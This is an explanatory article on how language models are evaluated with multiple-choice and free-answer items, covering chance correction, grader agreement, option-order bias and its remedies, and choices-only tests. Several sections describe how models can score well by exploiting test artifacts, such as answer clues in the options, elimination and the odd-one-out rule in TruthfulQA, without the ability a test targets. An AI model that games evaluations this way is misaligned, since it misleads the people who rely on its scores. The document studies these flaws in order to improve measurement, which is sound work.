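# Multiple-choice and open-ended questions in language model evaluation

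## Item formats and what a test score is meant to measure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by choosing among them, one token (often a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question, or item, can take several formats. In a multiple-choice format, the model gets a list of possible answers and names one. In an open-ended format, it gets only the question and writes an answer, which a person or program must then grade. Other formats use the listed answers without showing the model the whole list.

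The question format can change a published score substantially. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compares the scores that different sources reported for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation. Both sources put 25 solved examples before each question, but the leaderboard computed probabilities for the text of each answer, while Meta showed the options with letters and scored the letter. Llama 3 8B led the older Llama 2 13B by less than one point on the leaderboard and by eleven points in Meta's figures.

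### One question in four formats

*OLMES* includes this example from ARC-Easy: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The question text without its answer options is called the stem. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Iron is the key, the option that counts as correct. The other three are distractors, which Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, define as plausible-sounding wrong answers that test for misunderstandings.

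| Format | What the model receives | What the evaluator gets back | When the item counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The stem and all four options, lettered A to D | A letter | The letter is B |
| Cloze scoring | The stem, followed by one option's text at a time | Four probabilities, one per option | "Iron" has the highest probability, usually after an adjustment for length |
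| One-at-a-time verification | The stem with a single option, in four separate queries | Four verdicts, true or false | True for iron, false for the other three |
| Free answer | The stem alone | A text in the model's own words | A grader accepts the text |

Evaluators determine a model's multiple-choice answer in one of two ways. If the model was trained only to continue text, they end the prompt with "Answer:" and take the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model trained for conversation usually writes a reply, often with its reasoning, and a script extracts the letter. Spacing also matters, because most models treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list of options so that it is the same token as the letter in the answer.

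Cloze scoring takes its name from fill-in-the-gap exercises. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows the strings scored for a question about renewable energy, which are the letters A to D in multiple choice and the words coal, oil, solar and natural gas in cloze scoring. Natural gas is at a disadvantage because it is longer than the others, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every further token lowers it. If a one-token answer has probability 0.3 and each token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, the longer answer scores lower on the raw product (0.25) but higher on the average per token (a geometric mean of 0.5).

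Evaluators therefore divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens or characters. Another correction subtracts the log-probability of the same answer after "Answer:" alone, without the question, so that common words don't get an advantage. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) gives an item on which the winning answer depends on the correction. No correction works for an option such as "none of the above", because the model isn't shown the other options. The words "which of the following" in the item about Earth's core also have no meaning without the list.

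In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give credit in one-at-a-time verification only if the model accepts the key and rejects every distractor. A model that accepts both iron and magma fails the item, although it might well have picked iron from the full list.

A free-response version needs a reworded stem, such as "What material makes up most of Earth's core?" The model may reply "iron", "mostly iron, with some nickel" or just "metal". In answer matching, a second language model receives the question, the reply and a reference answer (usually the correct option from the multiple-choice version) and decides whether the reply and the reference mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues instructed this grader to accept a reply with more detail than the reference and reject one with less, so "mostly iron, with some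 nickel" should pass and "metal" should fail. In reference-free judging, the grading model must decide from its own knowledge whether the reply is right.

### The set of correct answers

Chandak and colleagues describe the difference between writing and picking in terms of sets. Let Q be the stem and A the set of all correct answers to it, in every acceptable wording. A free answer R is correct if it belongs to that set:

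R ∈ A

For a multiple-choice item, the test-maker takes a single member *a* of the set, adds a few wrong answers from outside it, and gives the model Q together with the whole list. Now the response is correct only if

R = *a*

The model no longer has to produce a member of A. It has to separate one member from a handful of non-members.

Choosing the right answer from a list may take less knowledge than producing it. A model that had learned only that Earth's core is metallic could pick iron, the only metal on the list, and still write "nickel" when it has no list. Because one of the options is guaranteed to be right, a model can also find it by elimination, and sometimes the options reveal the answer even without the question. Verification, where a model judges whether a given answer is correct, offers no such guarantee. Chandak and colleagues observe that a perfect verifier could solve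 any multiple-choice item by checking each option, but a perfect chooser could not verify answers, because a verifier may be given a single wrong answer with nothing to compare it to.

Test-makers had good reason to accept these drawbacks, because A, the set of acceptable answers, is often too large to list. When A has one member, a program can grade by comparing strings, as in some older benchmarks whose answers are passages copied from a text. Mathematics is also manageable. One half can be written in endlessly many ways, but algebra software can check whether two expressions are equal. Ordinary language has no such rule. Nobody can list every acceptable way of saying that the core is mostly iron, and a program that only looks for the word "iron" would also accept "nickel, not iron". Automatic measures that count the word sequences shared by an answer and a reference agree only weakly with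 human graders.

People can grade free-form answers, but slowly. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, annotators needed about a minute to grade each answer to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of some 12,000 items on academic and professional subjects. At that rate, one person would need about 200 hours to grade one model on the whole set. Multiple choice reduces grading to comparing two letters, and outside mathematics and programming, few other methods worked at this scale until language models became better graders.

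### Construct, validity and reliability

A test's construct is the ability or disposition it is meant to measure. For the item about Earth's core, the construct might be knowledge of geology, the ability to answer a pupil's question, or skill at school examinations. Validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim based on it, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. A score of 80% on four-option geology questions may be good evidence that a model can recognize the right answer among the options but weak evidence that it can explain the subject. Reliability is the degree to which the score would stay the same if the test were repeated, for example with the options in another order or with another grader.

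A test can target the right ability without measuring it reliably, or the reverse. Chandak and colleagues consider multiple choice a poor measure of the ability to generate answers, but a reliable measure of how well a model does on multiple-choice tests. They add that answer matching with 2023 language models would have been no improvement. It would have targeted the right ability, but those models matched answers too poorly for the grading to be usable.

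Balepur and colleagues argue more broadly that picking an answer tests a different construct, which they call validation, from the generation that writing and coding require. They estimate that only 7.2% of queries in a collection of ChatGPT users' requests asked for validation, meaning the evaluation or comparison of material already provided. This is a strong argument against ranking general assistants by multiple choice alone. It is a weaker argument against using the format to test knowledge, because a score could still support claims about writing if models that pick answers well also write well. Balepur and colleagues doubt that they do, and cite work that found inconsistencies between the answers models picked and those they wrote.

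### Correcting for chance

With four options, blind guessing earns 25%, and a raw score of 70% contains some luck. To estimate how much, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the items and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

Solving for *s* gives the chance-corrected score:

*s* = (accuracy − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

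Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. On 100 items, this corresponds to a model that knows 60 answers, guesses on the other 40, and gets 10 of those right by luck. Examiners who subtract a third of a point for each wrong answer get the same result, 70 − 30/3 = 60. With ten options, the corrected score would be 0.67.

The correction accounts only for blind guessing. If the model could always rule out two distractors before guessing, it would be right on half of its guesses, and an accuracy of 70% would mean that it knew only 40% of the answers. The formula also has to change for other formats. In one-at-a-time verification, a model that flipped a coin for each verdict would get a four-option item right one time in sixteen. Luck adds almost nothing to the score on free answers with many possible replies.

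Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use the same reasoning to measure how much a model gains from seeing the options. They take its accuracy on free answers, add the points it would get by guessing blindly on the items it missed, and subtract the total from its multiple-choice accuracy. If a model scores 50% on free answers and 70% with four options, the predicted score is 50 + 50/4 = 62.5%, so the options added 7.5 points beyond what blind guessing would.

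Graders can agree by luck too. If 70% of a model's answers are right, an automatic grader that stamps every answer "correct" agrees with a careful human on 70% of them. Scott's pi corrects for this with a formula of the same shape:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If *m* is the average of the shares that the two graders mark as correct, then P_e = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². For the grader that marks every answer as correct, *m* is 0.85 and P_e is 0.745, so pi is about −0.18, which is worse than chance. A grader that marks 70% as correct, as the human does, and agrees with the human on 90% of the answers has a pi of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

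Chandak and colleagues prefer pi to the better-known Cohen's kappa because, at a given level of raw agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' overall pass rates differ more. Kappa would give a score of 0 to a grader that marks every answer correct.

### From Kelly's reading test to current benchmarks

Grading was already a concern in 1914, when the American educationist Frederick J. Kelly wrote his doctoral dissertation on teachers' marks. Marks varied from one teacher to the next and took too much time, as the humanities scholar Cathy Davidson recounts in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*. Kelly's remedy was to ask questions with one wholly right answer. An item in his reading test names a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf, and asks pupils to draw a line around the animal that is useful on a farm. A pupil who underlined the cow instead got no credit. The state printer in Topeka produced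 Kelly's *The Kansas silent reading test* in 1915, and his journal article followed in February 1916, so the literature dates the invention of multiple choice anywhere from 1914 to 1916. Machines later made the tests cheap to score. In 1937, IBM began selling a device that scored pencil marks, according to Hack Education's *multiple choice testing machines* (2015).

Computer scientists borrowed questions from human examinations early on. MCTest (2013), an early set made for machines, has 660 children's stories with four-option questions about them. MMLU (2020) extended the format to 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. For some years, though, most developers used cloze scoring, which doesn't show the model the options. In 2022, Robinson and colleagues called this method nearly universal for large language models and knew of only a few papers that had put the lettered options in the prompt. Listing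 the options later became the usual practice. Balepur and colleagues counted multiple choice in 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and in February 2026 Lee and colleagues still described it as a de facto standard.

The best-known harder benchmarks use different formats. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is multiple choice with four options. Chandak and colleagues have also published a free-answer version, but they judged only 126 of the questions to make sense without the options and have a single answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, mixes multiple choice with short free answers, which a language model grades by answer matching. Its overall accuracy therefore combines questions that a guesser can sometimes get right with questions that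 a guesser will almost always miss, so correcting it for chance requires knowing the proportion of each.

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, uses free-form answers throughout. Question writers were asked for questions with one short, indisputable answer that would not change over time. BrowseComp, a successor from an overlapping team, applies the same rule to facts that a model has to find on the web, and also relies on answer matching. Both keep the set of correct answers small by selecting questions carefully, which excludes anything without a short, settled answer.

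## Experiments that change the order of the answer options

In a reordering experiment, researchers give a model the same question again, changing only the order of the options or their letters. The correct option stays the same, so if the model picks an option with different content, either the new presentation changed its answer or its answers vary from run to run. Researchers distinguish position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list, from label bias, a preference for its letter. An ordinary test can't separate the two, because the first option is always A.

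*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes how Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answered a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model was asked four times, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical rotated so that each appeared at A once. It answered A every time, so it was right only once. Yet its probabilities showed some knowledge of the answer. In the three orders it got wrong, it gave heat, the correct answer, 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and nearly all the rest went to the option at A.

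Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option items and picks A on the other 40. It scores 100% if every key is A and 60% if every key is D. If the keys are spread evenly over the four letters, a quarter of its 40 guesses are right and it scores 70%, the same as the random guesser in the earlier example of chance correction, which also knew 60 answers. Balanced keys therefore keep the bias from affecting the total score, but they also make it impossible to detect the bias from that score.

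To find the bias, researchers calculate accuracy separately for the items whose correct answer is A, those whose correct answer is B, and so on. The A-picking model gets 100% of the first group right and 60% of each of the others. Researchers often summarize these figures with their standard deviation, which is 17.3 percentage points here and would be close to zero for the random guesser.

Correct answers may not be spread evenly across the letters, especially if a language model wrote the test. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined questions written by several families of models and found that D was the correct answer too rarely in almost every case. If D were never correct and the other three letters were correct equally often, the A-picking model would score 73%.

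### The first measurements

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92.3% on a set of three-option logic puzzles. They could raise that score to 97.3% or lower it to 84.2% by choosing the order of the options separately for each puzzle. This gap of 13.1 points was the smallest they found without solved examples in the prompt. The largest was 74.1 points, for the older InstructGPT, which scored between 24.6% and 98.7% on the same puzzles. Later papers often quote these gaps as about 13% to 75%.

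The experimenters use the answer key to produce both scores in each gap. For the high score, they choose an order that leads the model to the right answer, and for the low score, one that leads it away. Real tests don't choose orders this way. The same procedure would give the A-picking model 100% and 60%, a gap of 40 points, although it would score 70% on any balanced test. The random guesser would show nearly the same gap if the experimenters tried all 24 orders, because it would almost certainly guess right at least once and wrong at least once. The gap is best read as a count of questions on which the model's answer can change, and it is little help in estimating how far a published score could drift.

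Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation fits this reading. They conjecture that when a model is uncertain which of its top two or three options is correct, the order of the options affects which one it picks. The gaps between orders were larger where error rates were higher. Some of the sensitivity comes from the questions, since more than 60% of the items on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order were also sensitive for InstructGPT, and many had near-synonyms among the options. One item asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive".

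Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used a design closer to the worked example. They moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter and compared the scores for the four letters. The open model llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% with all of them at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. With every correct answer at A, llama-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which led by 14 points on the original test.

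The favored position differed even between two versions of the same model. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the experiment on eleven open models. Llama 2 7B scored 66.4% when all the correct answers were at A and 30.4% when they were all at B. The version that Meta had trained for conversation scored 30.8% and 69.4%. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that all models favor the first option.

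### Letter or place in the list

Moving the correct answer from A to D changes both its letter and its place, so these results can't separate label bias from position bias. To try to separate them, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. A preference for first place would then no longer favor any one letter. But the standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across letters hardly changed on MMLU, from 5.5 points to 5.1. When they instead removed the letters and asked the model to write out the option it chose, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. From these and similar results on other models, they concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and irregular.

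In the second experiment, however, Zheng and colleagues not only removed the letters but also changed how they read the open models' answers, comparing the probabilities of the option texts instead of the letters. Some of the improvement may come from this change. The improvement also wasn't universal, since the bias of Llama 2 13B and 70B grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the letter shuffling, but its effect on bias varied so much between models that they could not rule out position bias. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either only the symbols or only the option texts. Bias rose and fell unpredictably under both shuffles, whereas one of them should have reduced it consistently if one kind of bias had dominated. They reported that they could not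 work out how much each kind contributed.

Their second experiment was small, with about 300 items from three MMLU subjects. Each letter was the correct answer to only about 75 items, so chance alone would typically shift each accuracy figure by five or six percentage points, which could hide a moderate effect. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes Zheng and colleagues' claim about the main cause.

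### How PriDe corrects for a preference

The correction that Zheng and colleagues propose works without settling this dispute. Their method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things, a fixed preference for that letter and a belief about the option that stands beside it:

P(letter *i*) ∝ prior(letter *i*) × belief(option at *i*)

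Because a letter always comes with the same place in the list, the prior includes both label bias and position bias.

Suppose an item has two options, X and Y, and a model gives Y twice the weight of X but gives the letter A three times the weight of the letter B. With X at A and Y at B, the odds of A to B are 3 × 1 to 1 × 2, so the model gives A a probability of 60% and answers X. With the options swapped, the odds are 3 × 2 to 1 × 1, so A gets 86% and the model answers Y.

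PriDe estimates the prior by averaging each letter's log-probability over the rotations, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of its probabilities. Each letter has been paired with each option exactly once, so the beliefs contribute equally to both letters and cancel when the letters are compared. For A, the geometric mean of 0.60 and 0.857 is 0.717. For B, the geometric mean of 0.40 and 0.143 is 0.239. The ratio is three to one, which is the preference for A. Rescaled to sum to 1, the prior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

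The last step is to divide each letter's probability by its prior. In the first order, A had 0.60 and B had 0.40. Dividing gives 0.8 for X and 1.6 for Y, so Y now leads X by two to one, as it does in the model's belief. The method doesn't require knowing which option is correct.

To reduce the number of model runs, PriDe rotates the options only for a small random sample of items, for example 5% of the test. It averages the priors from these items and applies the average to all the others, which need only one run each. For 1,000 four-option items, this takes 200 runs for the sample and 950 for the rest. Rotating every item would take 4,000 runs, and trying all 24 orders of each item would take 24,000.

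The saving depends on a model's preference being much the same for every question. Zheng and colleagues found moderate similarity across subjects, and a prior estimated on one subject also reduced bias on another, though accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. If the preference depends on which options the model is uncertain between, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest, a single prior can remove only the average preference. The method also needs probabilities for the letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. For a model that writes pages of reasoning before each answer, that sampling would take more computation than the rotations.

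### How much bias remained in 2026

Evaluators replaced most of these models long ago. Some of the strongest evidence on newer ones comes from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which has five options per question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on 1,037 past questions with the options in their original order and again after one shuffle. The six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored between 93% and 99%, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. The two small models scored 57% and 63%, and their scores also changed by less than a point, although 25% to 30% of their answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

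Stable totals are limited evidence against a letter preference here, because both versions of the test spread the correct answers over all the letters. The A-picking model would get the same expected score on both, and it would gain about as many items as it lost, as the two small models did. Ku's check of how often the models chose each letter is more informative, because a model that favored a letter would choose it too often. No model's choices departed significantly from an even spread.

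The small models therefore look erratic rather than biased. When Ku gave them the same questions five times without changing the prompt, they gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the items. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) formally distinguishes position bias from sensitivity to order. A model has no position bias if its predictions never change with the order, but they may also change in a model without position bias.

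The larger models made too few mistakes on the LSAT for it to reveal much bias. GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, ceiling effects hid it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a more sensitive test. They put every correct answer in MMLU under the same letter, then repeated the test for each of the other letters. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points, for five of the eight models they tested. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, though two of the four prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

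| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce position bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but size explains little of the difference among the others. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 3.8 points, while the much larger Qwen3-235B had 6.6 and GPT-5.2 had 4.4. GPT-5.2 also had its largest gap when the prompt combined examples with reasoning. Examples can add bias if their correct answers are unevenly spread across the option positions, which may be why five examples raised the gap of Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3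 to 56.9 points.

A good result in English may not carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, compared with 4.1 to 6.0 on Spanish, Arabic and Japanese ones. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues also describe models with an extended reasoning mode as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's gap was already only 1.5 points with the mode off, so the evidence that the mode reduces position bias comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2.

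Reasoning can make position bias worse when a question has no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters a series of economic choices and estimated a coefficient for position bias, where zero means none. When the models explained their reasoning first, the coefficient for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen 3 8B's went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. One explanation that fits both sets of results is that reasoning reduces position bias by leading the model to a definite answer, which a knowledge question has but a choice between two gambles may not.

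Models that answer questions about video show a smaller, more specific bias. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models answered questions about long videos after seeing eight attempts by another model. On 500 five-option questions, the weak Phi-3.5-Vision chose A 4.4 percentage points more often than A was correct, or 8.0 points when it saw more frames. For every more capable model, the difference was within 1.4 points. But models at all levels, including frontier models, chose the last option less often than they should have. Phi-3.5-Vision chose A significantly too often only when it replied with a bare letter instead of the requested format.

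Individual models can still be sensitive to option order on particular tests. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, ran almost all its multiple-choice sets once in the original order and twice shuffled. Smaller models tended to vary more, but the order affected some frontier models too. On one small set, Grok 4's score varied more between orders than between repeated runs in the same order.

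All these tests use short lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of options from 5 to 160, as in a task where a model must find the right diagnosis in a long catalogue. Accuracy fell across models and tasks, and the models increasingly chose options near the top. Llama 3.1 8B found the correct answer less often the later it appeared. Prompt length alone didn't explain the decline, since adding more than 7,000 tokens of irrelevant text barely changed that model's accuracy on one task. The preference for early options persisted when Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, which points to position bias rather than label bias in long lists. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did not stop the decline.

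Moving every correct answer to the same letter usually shifts a frontier model's score by a few points on English knowledge questions with four or five options. Most of this effect cancels out on a benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. Small models, other languages and longer lists of options still need to be checked.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to put the options in random order, which takes no extra runs. This prevents an uneven answer key from favoring one model over another, but the answer to any single item still depends on its particular order. Shuffling also makes some items nonsensical, such as those with an option that reads "both A and B". Alzahrani and colleagues had to check three subjects by hand and rewrite such items before shuffling them. Reordering also doesn't remove clues in the wording of the options, as *Gated Against One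 Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out.

An evaluator can average over permutations in two ways. One is to score each order separately and average the scores, which gives the A-picking model exactly 70%. The other is to average each option's probability over all the orders and take the option with the highest average as the model's single answer. In the radiator example, a vote over the four orders would tie, with one vote per option. Averaging the probabilities would select heat, because it kept a large share even when it wasn't at A. Averaging probabilities can therefore recover partial knowledge that position bias had overridden.

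Testing several orders requires a separate run for each one. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a benchmark on gene knowledge, rotates the key through every position, which turns 2,710 questions into 9,010 runs for each model. The extra runs are hard to justify for an expensive reasoning model with a bias of a point or two. They make more sense for long lists, where Lin and colleagues gained about 20 points with 160 options by combining Llama 3.1 8B's answers over several shuffled orders. Rotations also leave most neighboring options next to each other, so canceling effects that depend on which options are adjacent would require a wider set of orders.

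None of these methods removes lucky guesses. A stricter rule does, by giving credit only if the model chooses the key in every rotation. The A-picking model then scores 60%, the share it knows, because each of its guesses is right in only one of the four orders. A random guesser would get an unknown item right in all four orders only once in 256 attempts. The evaluator can stop at the first wrong answer, so only items that the model gets right in the first three orders need all four.

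| Remedy | Runs for 1,000 four-option items | Expected score of the A-picking model | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1,000 | 70% | Lucky guesses, and single answers that depend on the order |
| PriDe, with 5% of items rotated | 1,150 | 70% | Lucky guesses, and preferences that differ between questions |
| Averaging over rotations | 4,000 | 70% | Lucky guesses, and effects of adjacent options |
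| Averaging over all orders | 24,000 | 70% | Lucky guesses |
| Correct in every rotation | Up to 4,000 | 60% | Partial knowledge and occasional slips count as ignorance |

The strict rule also makes scores harder to interpret. Phi-3-mini would get no credit for the radiator question, although "heat" had the highest average probability. If a model knew 60% of the answers but made a random error on 2% of its runs, it would choose the key in all four rotations on only about 55% of the items. With ten options and ten rotations, the figure would fall to 49%, so scores under this rule are comparable only between tests that use the same number of orders.

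## Experiments that hide the question and show only the options

The options can reveal the correct answer whatever their order. In an MMLU-Pro chemistry item about a change in entropy, nine of the ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the correct one is a bare 0. In a biology item from the same benchmark, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and every other option lists three. Chandak and colleagues found both items among those a model had answered correctly without seeing the question.

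In a choices-only test, a model sees only the options and has to pick the correct one. If the options contained no clues, it could do no better than the majority baseline, the score for always choosing the letter that is most often correct. Researchers can prompt an ordinary model to choose, which measures how well it guesses with the abilities it already has. They can also train a classifier on option lists with the correct answers marked and test it on new lists, which measures how much the options reveal to a model that has learned what to look for.

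### Prompting a model with the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models choices-only prompts from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, which also lacked questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 70B had the widest margin, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 percentage points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so the models may have identified the correct answers by their style.

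The models might have memorized the test answers during training. To check, Balepur and colleagues gave them each question with four identical options, with blank options or with no options. Only a model that had memorized the letter of the correct answer could do well on these prompts, and the results exceeded the majority baseline in only one case, and barely. These prompts would not detect a model that had memorized the text of an answer but not its letter.

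An option may also look right or wrong on its own, for example because it contains the word "always". To test this, the experimenters showed each option separately, again without the question, and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the key and one distractor got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they were given all the options together, so they must also have been comparing options. If three numbers in a list are odd and one is even, for example, a model can pick out the even one only if it is given the whole list. On HellaSwag, two models did better with separate options, perhaps because its long options are hard to process together.

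A model may infer the hidden question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this method scored about as well as the choices-only prompt. The researchers then examined 50 ARC items that Llama 2 had answered correctly this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of these 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. In 50 items that Llama 2 answered incorrectly, its question never matched the original. Reconstructing the question therefore explains part of the choices-only score, but Llama 2 reached about two-thirds of the 50 correct answers some other way, including by luck.

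### Training a classifier on the options

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. The last column of the table shows their results corrected for chance.

| Benchmark | Options | Blind guessing | Classifier | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
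| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

SuperGPQA is a large set of graduate-level questions written with the help of language models. MMMU-Pro asks about images, and the classifier saw neither the images nor the questions. Chandak and colleagues treat the raw accuracies as lower bounds on the share of items that a model can solve without the question. But raw accuracy includes lucky guesses, so the figures corrected for guessing are better estimates.

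Adding distractors doesn't necessarily make a test harder to game. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten, with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. This lowered the blind-guessing score from 25% to 10%, yet the classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The classifier reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

Models normally take these tests without such training. When a benchmark had no separate training set, Chandak and colleagues trained the classifier on a random half of the test items and tested it on the other half, so the classifier could learn the habits of the people or programs that wrote that test. When they prompted Qwen3-4B with the options from MMLU-Pro without training it, it scored 23%, compared with 41% after training.

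The difference affects how much the clues could inflate a score. Suppose again that a model knows 60 of 100 answers, but each question now has ten options. It would score 64% if it guessed blindly on the other 40 questions. If it could pick the right answer to those questions from the options alone 23% of the time, it would score about 69%, and at 41%, about 76%. The usual correction, which allows only for blind guessing, would lower these last two scores to 66% and 74%.

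Chandak and colleagues relate the classifier's accuracy to total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|

Suppose that in a two-option test, 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones contain a hedge such as "it depends", independently of each other. A guesser who picks the hedged option whenever there is exactly one will be right on the 27% of items where only the correct answer has a hedge, and wrong on the 7% where only the wrong answer does. On the other 66%, both options or neither have a hedge, so the guesser picks at random and gets half of them right, for a total score of 60%.

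The guesser's task amounts to telling apart two kinds of list, those with the key first and those with the key second. A list with a hedge only in its first option has a probability of 0.27 if the key is first and 0.07 if it is second. For a list with a hedge only in its second option, these figures are reversed. The total variation distance between the two kinds of list is therefore 0.20, and the best possible accuracy follows from it:

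best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

Here that is 60%, the same as the guesser's score. Working backward, 83% on TruthfulQA v2 means the distance is at least 0.66. It could be greater, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed. For the same reason, a choices-only score at chance doesn't prove a test is free of clues.

### Repairs to TruthfulQA and HellaSwag

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses 817 questions to test whether models repeat common human misconceptions. It was designed for free answers and has many reference answers, including wrong ones that paraphrase each other. These paraphrases weaken the multiple-choice version, because when most of the options express the same misconception in different words, the one that disagrees is probably right.

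A model can apply this odd-one-out rule without reading the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released a version that pairs each correct answer with a single wrong one.

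The revised TruthfulQA gives only two options per question, so neither can be the odd one out. Even after the revision, the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones, and they open with "No" more often. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained still picked the true answer 83% of the time.

That is higher than the 79.6% for the original, but random guessing also scores higher with two options. If the original had four options, as Chandak and colleagues describe it, correcting for chance gives 73% for the original and 66% for the revision. These figures come from different methods, so they don't show whether the revision made the problem smaller or larger. But even after the revision removed the known clue, a model could still often pick the correct answer from the options alone.

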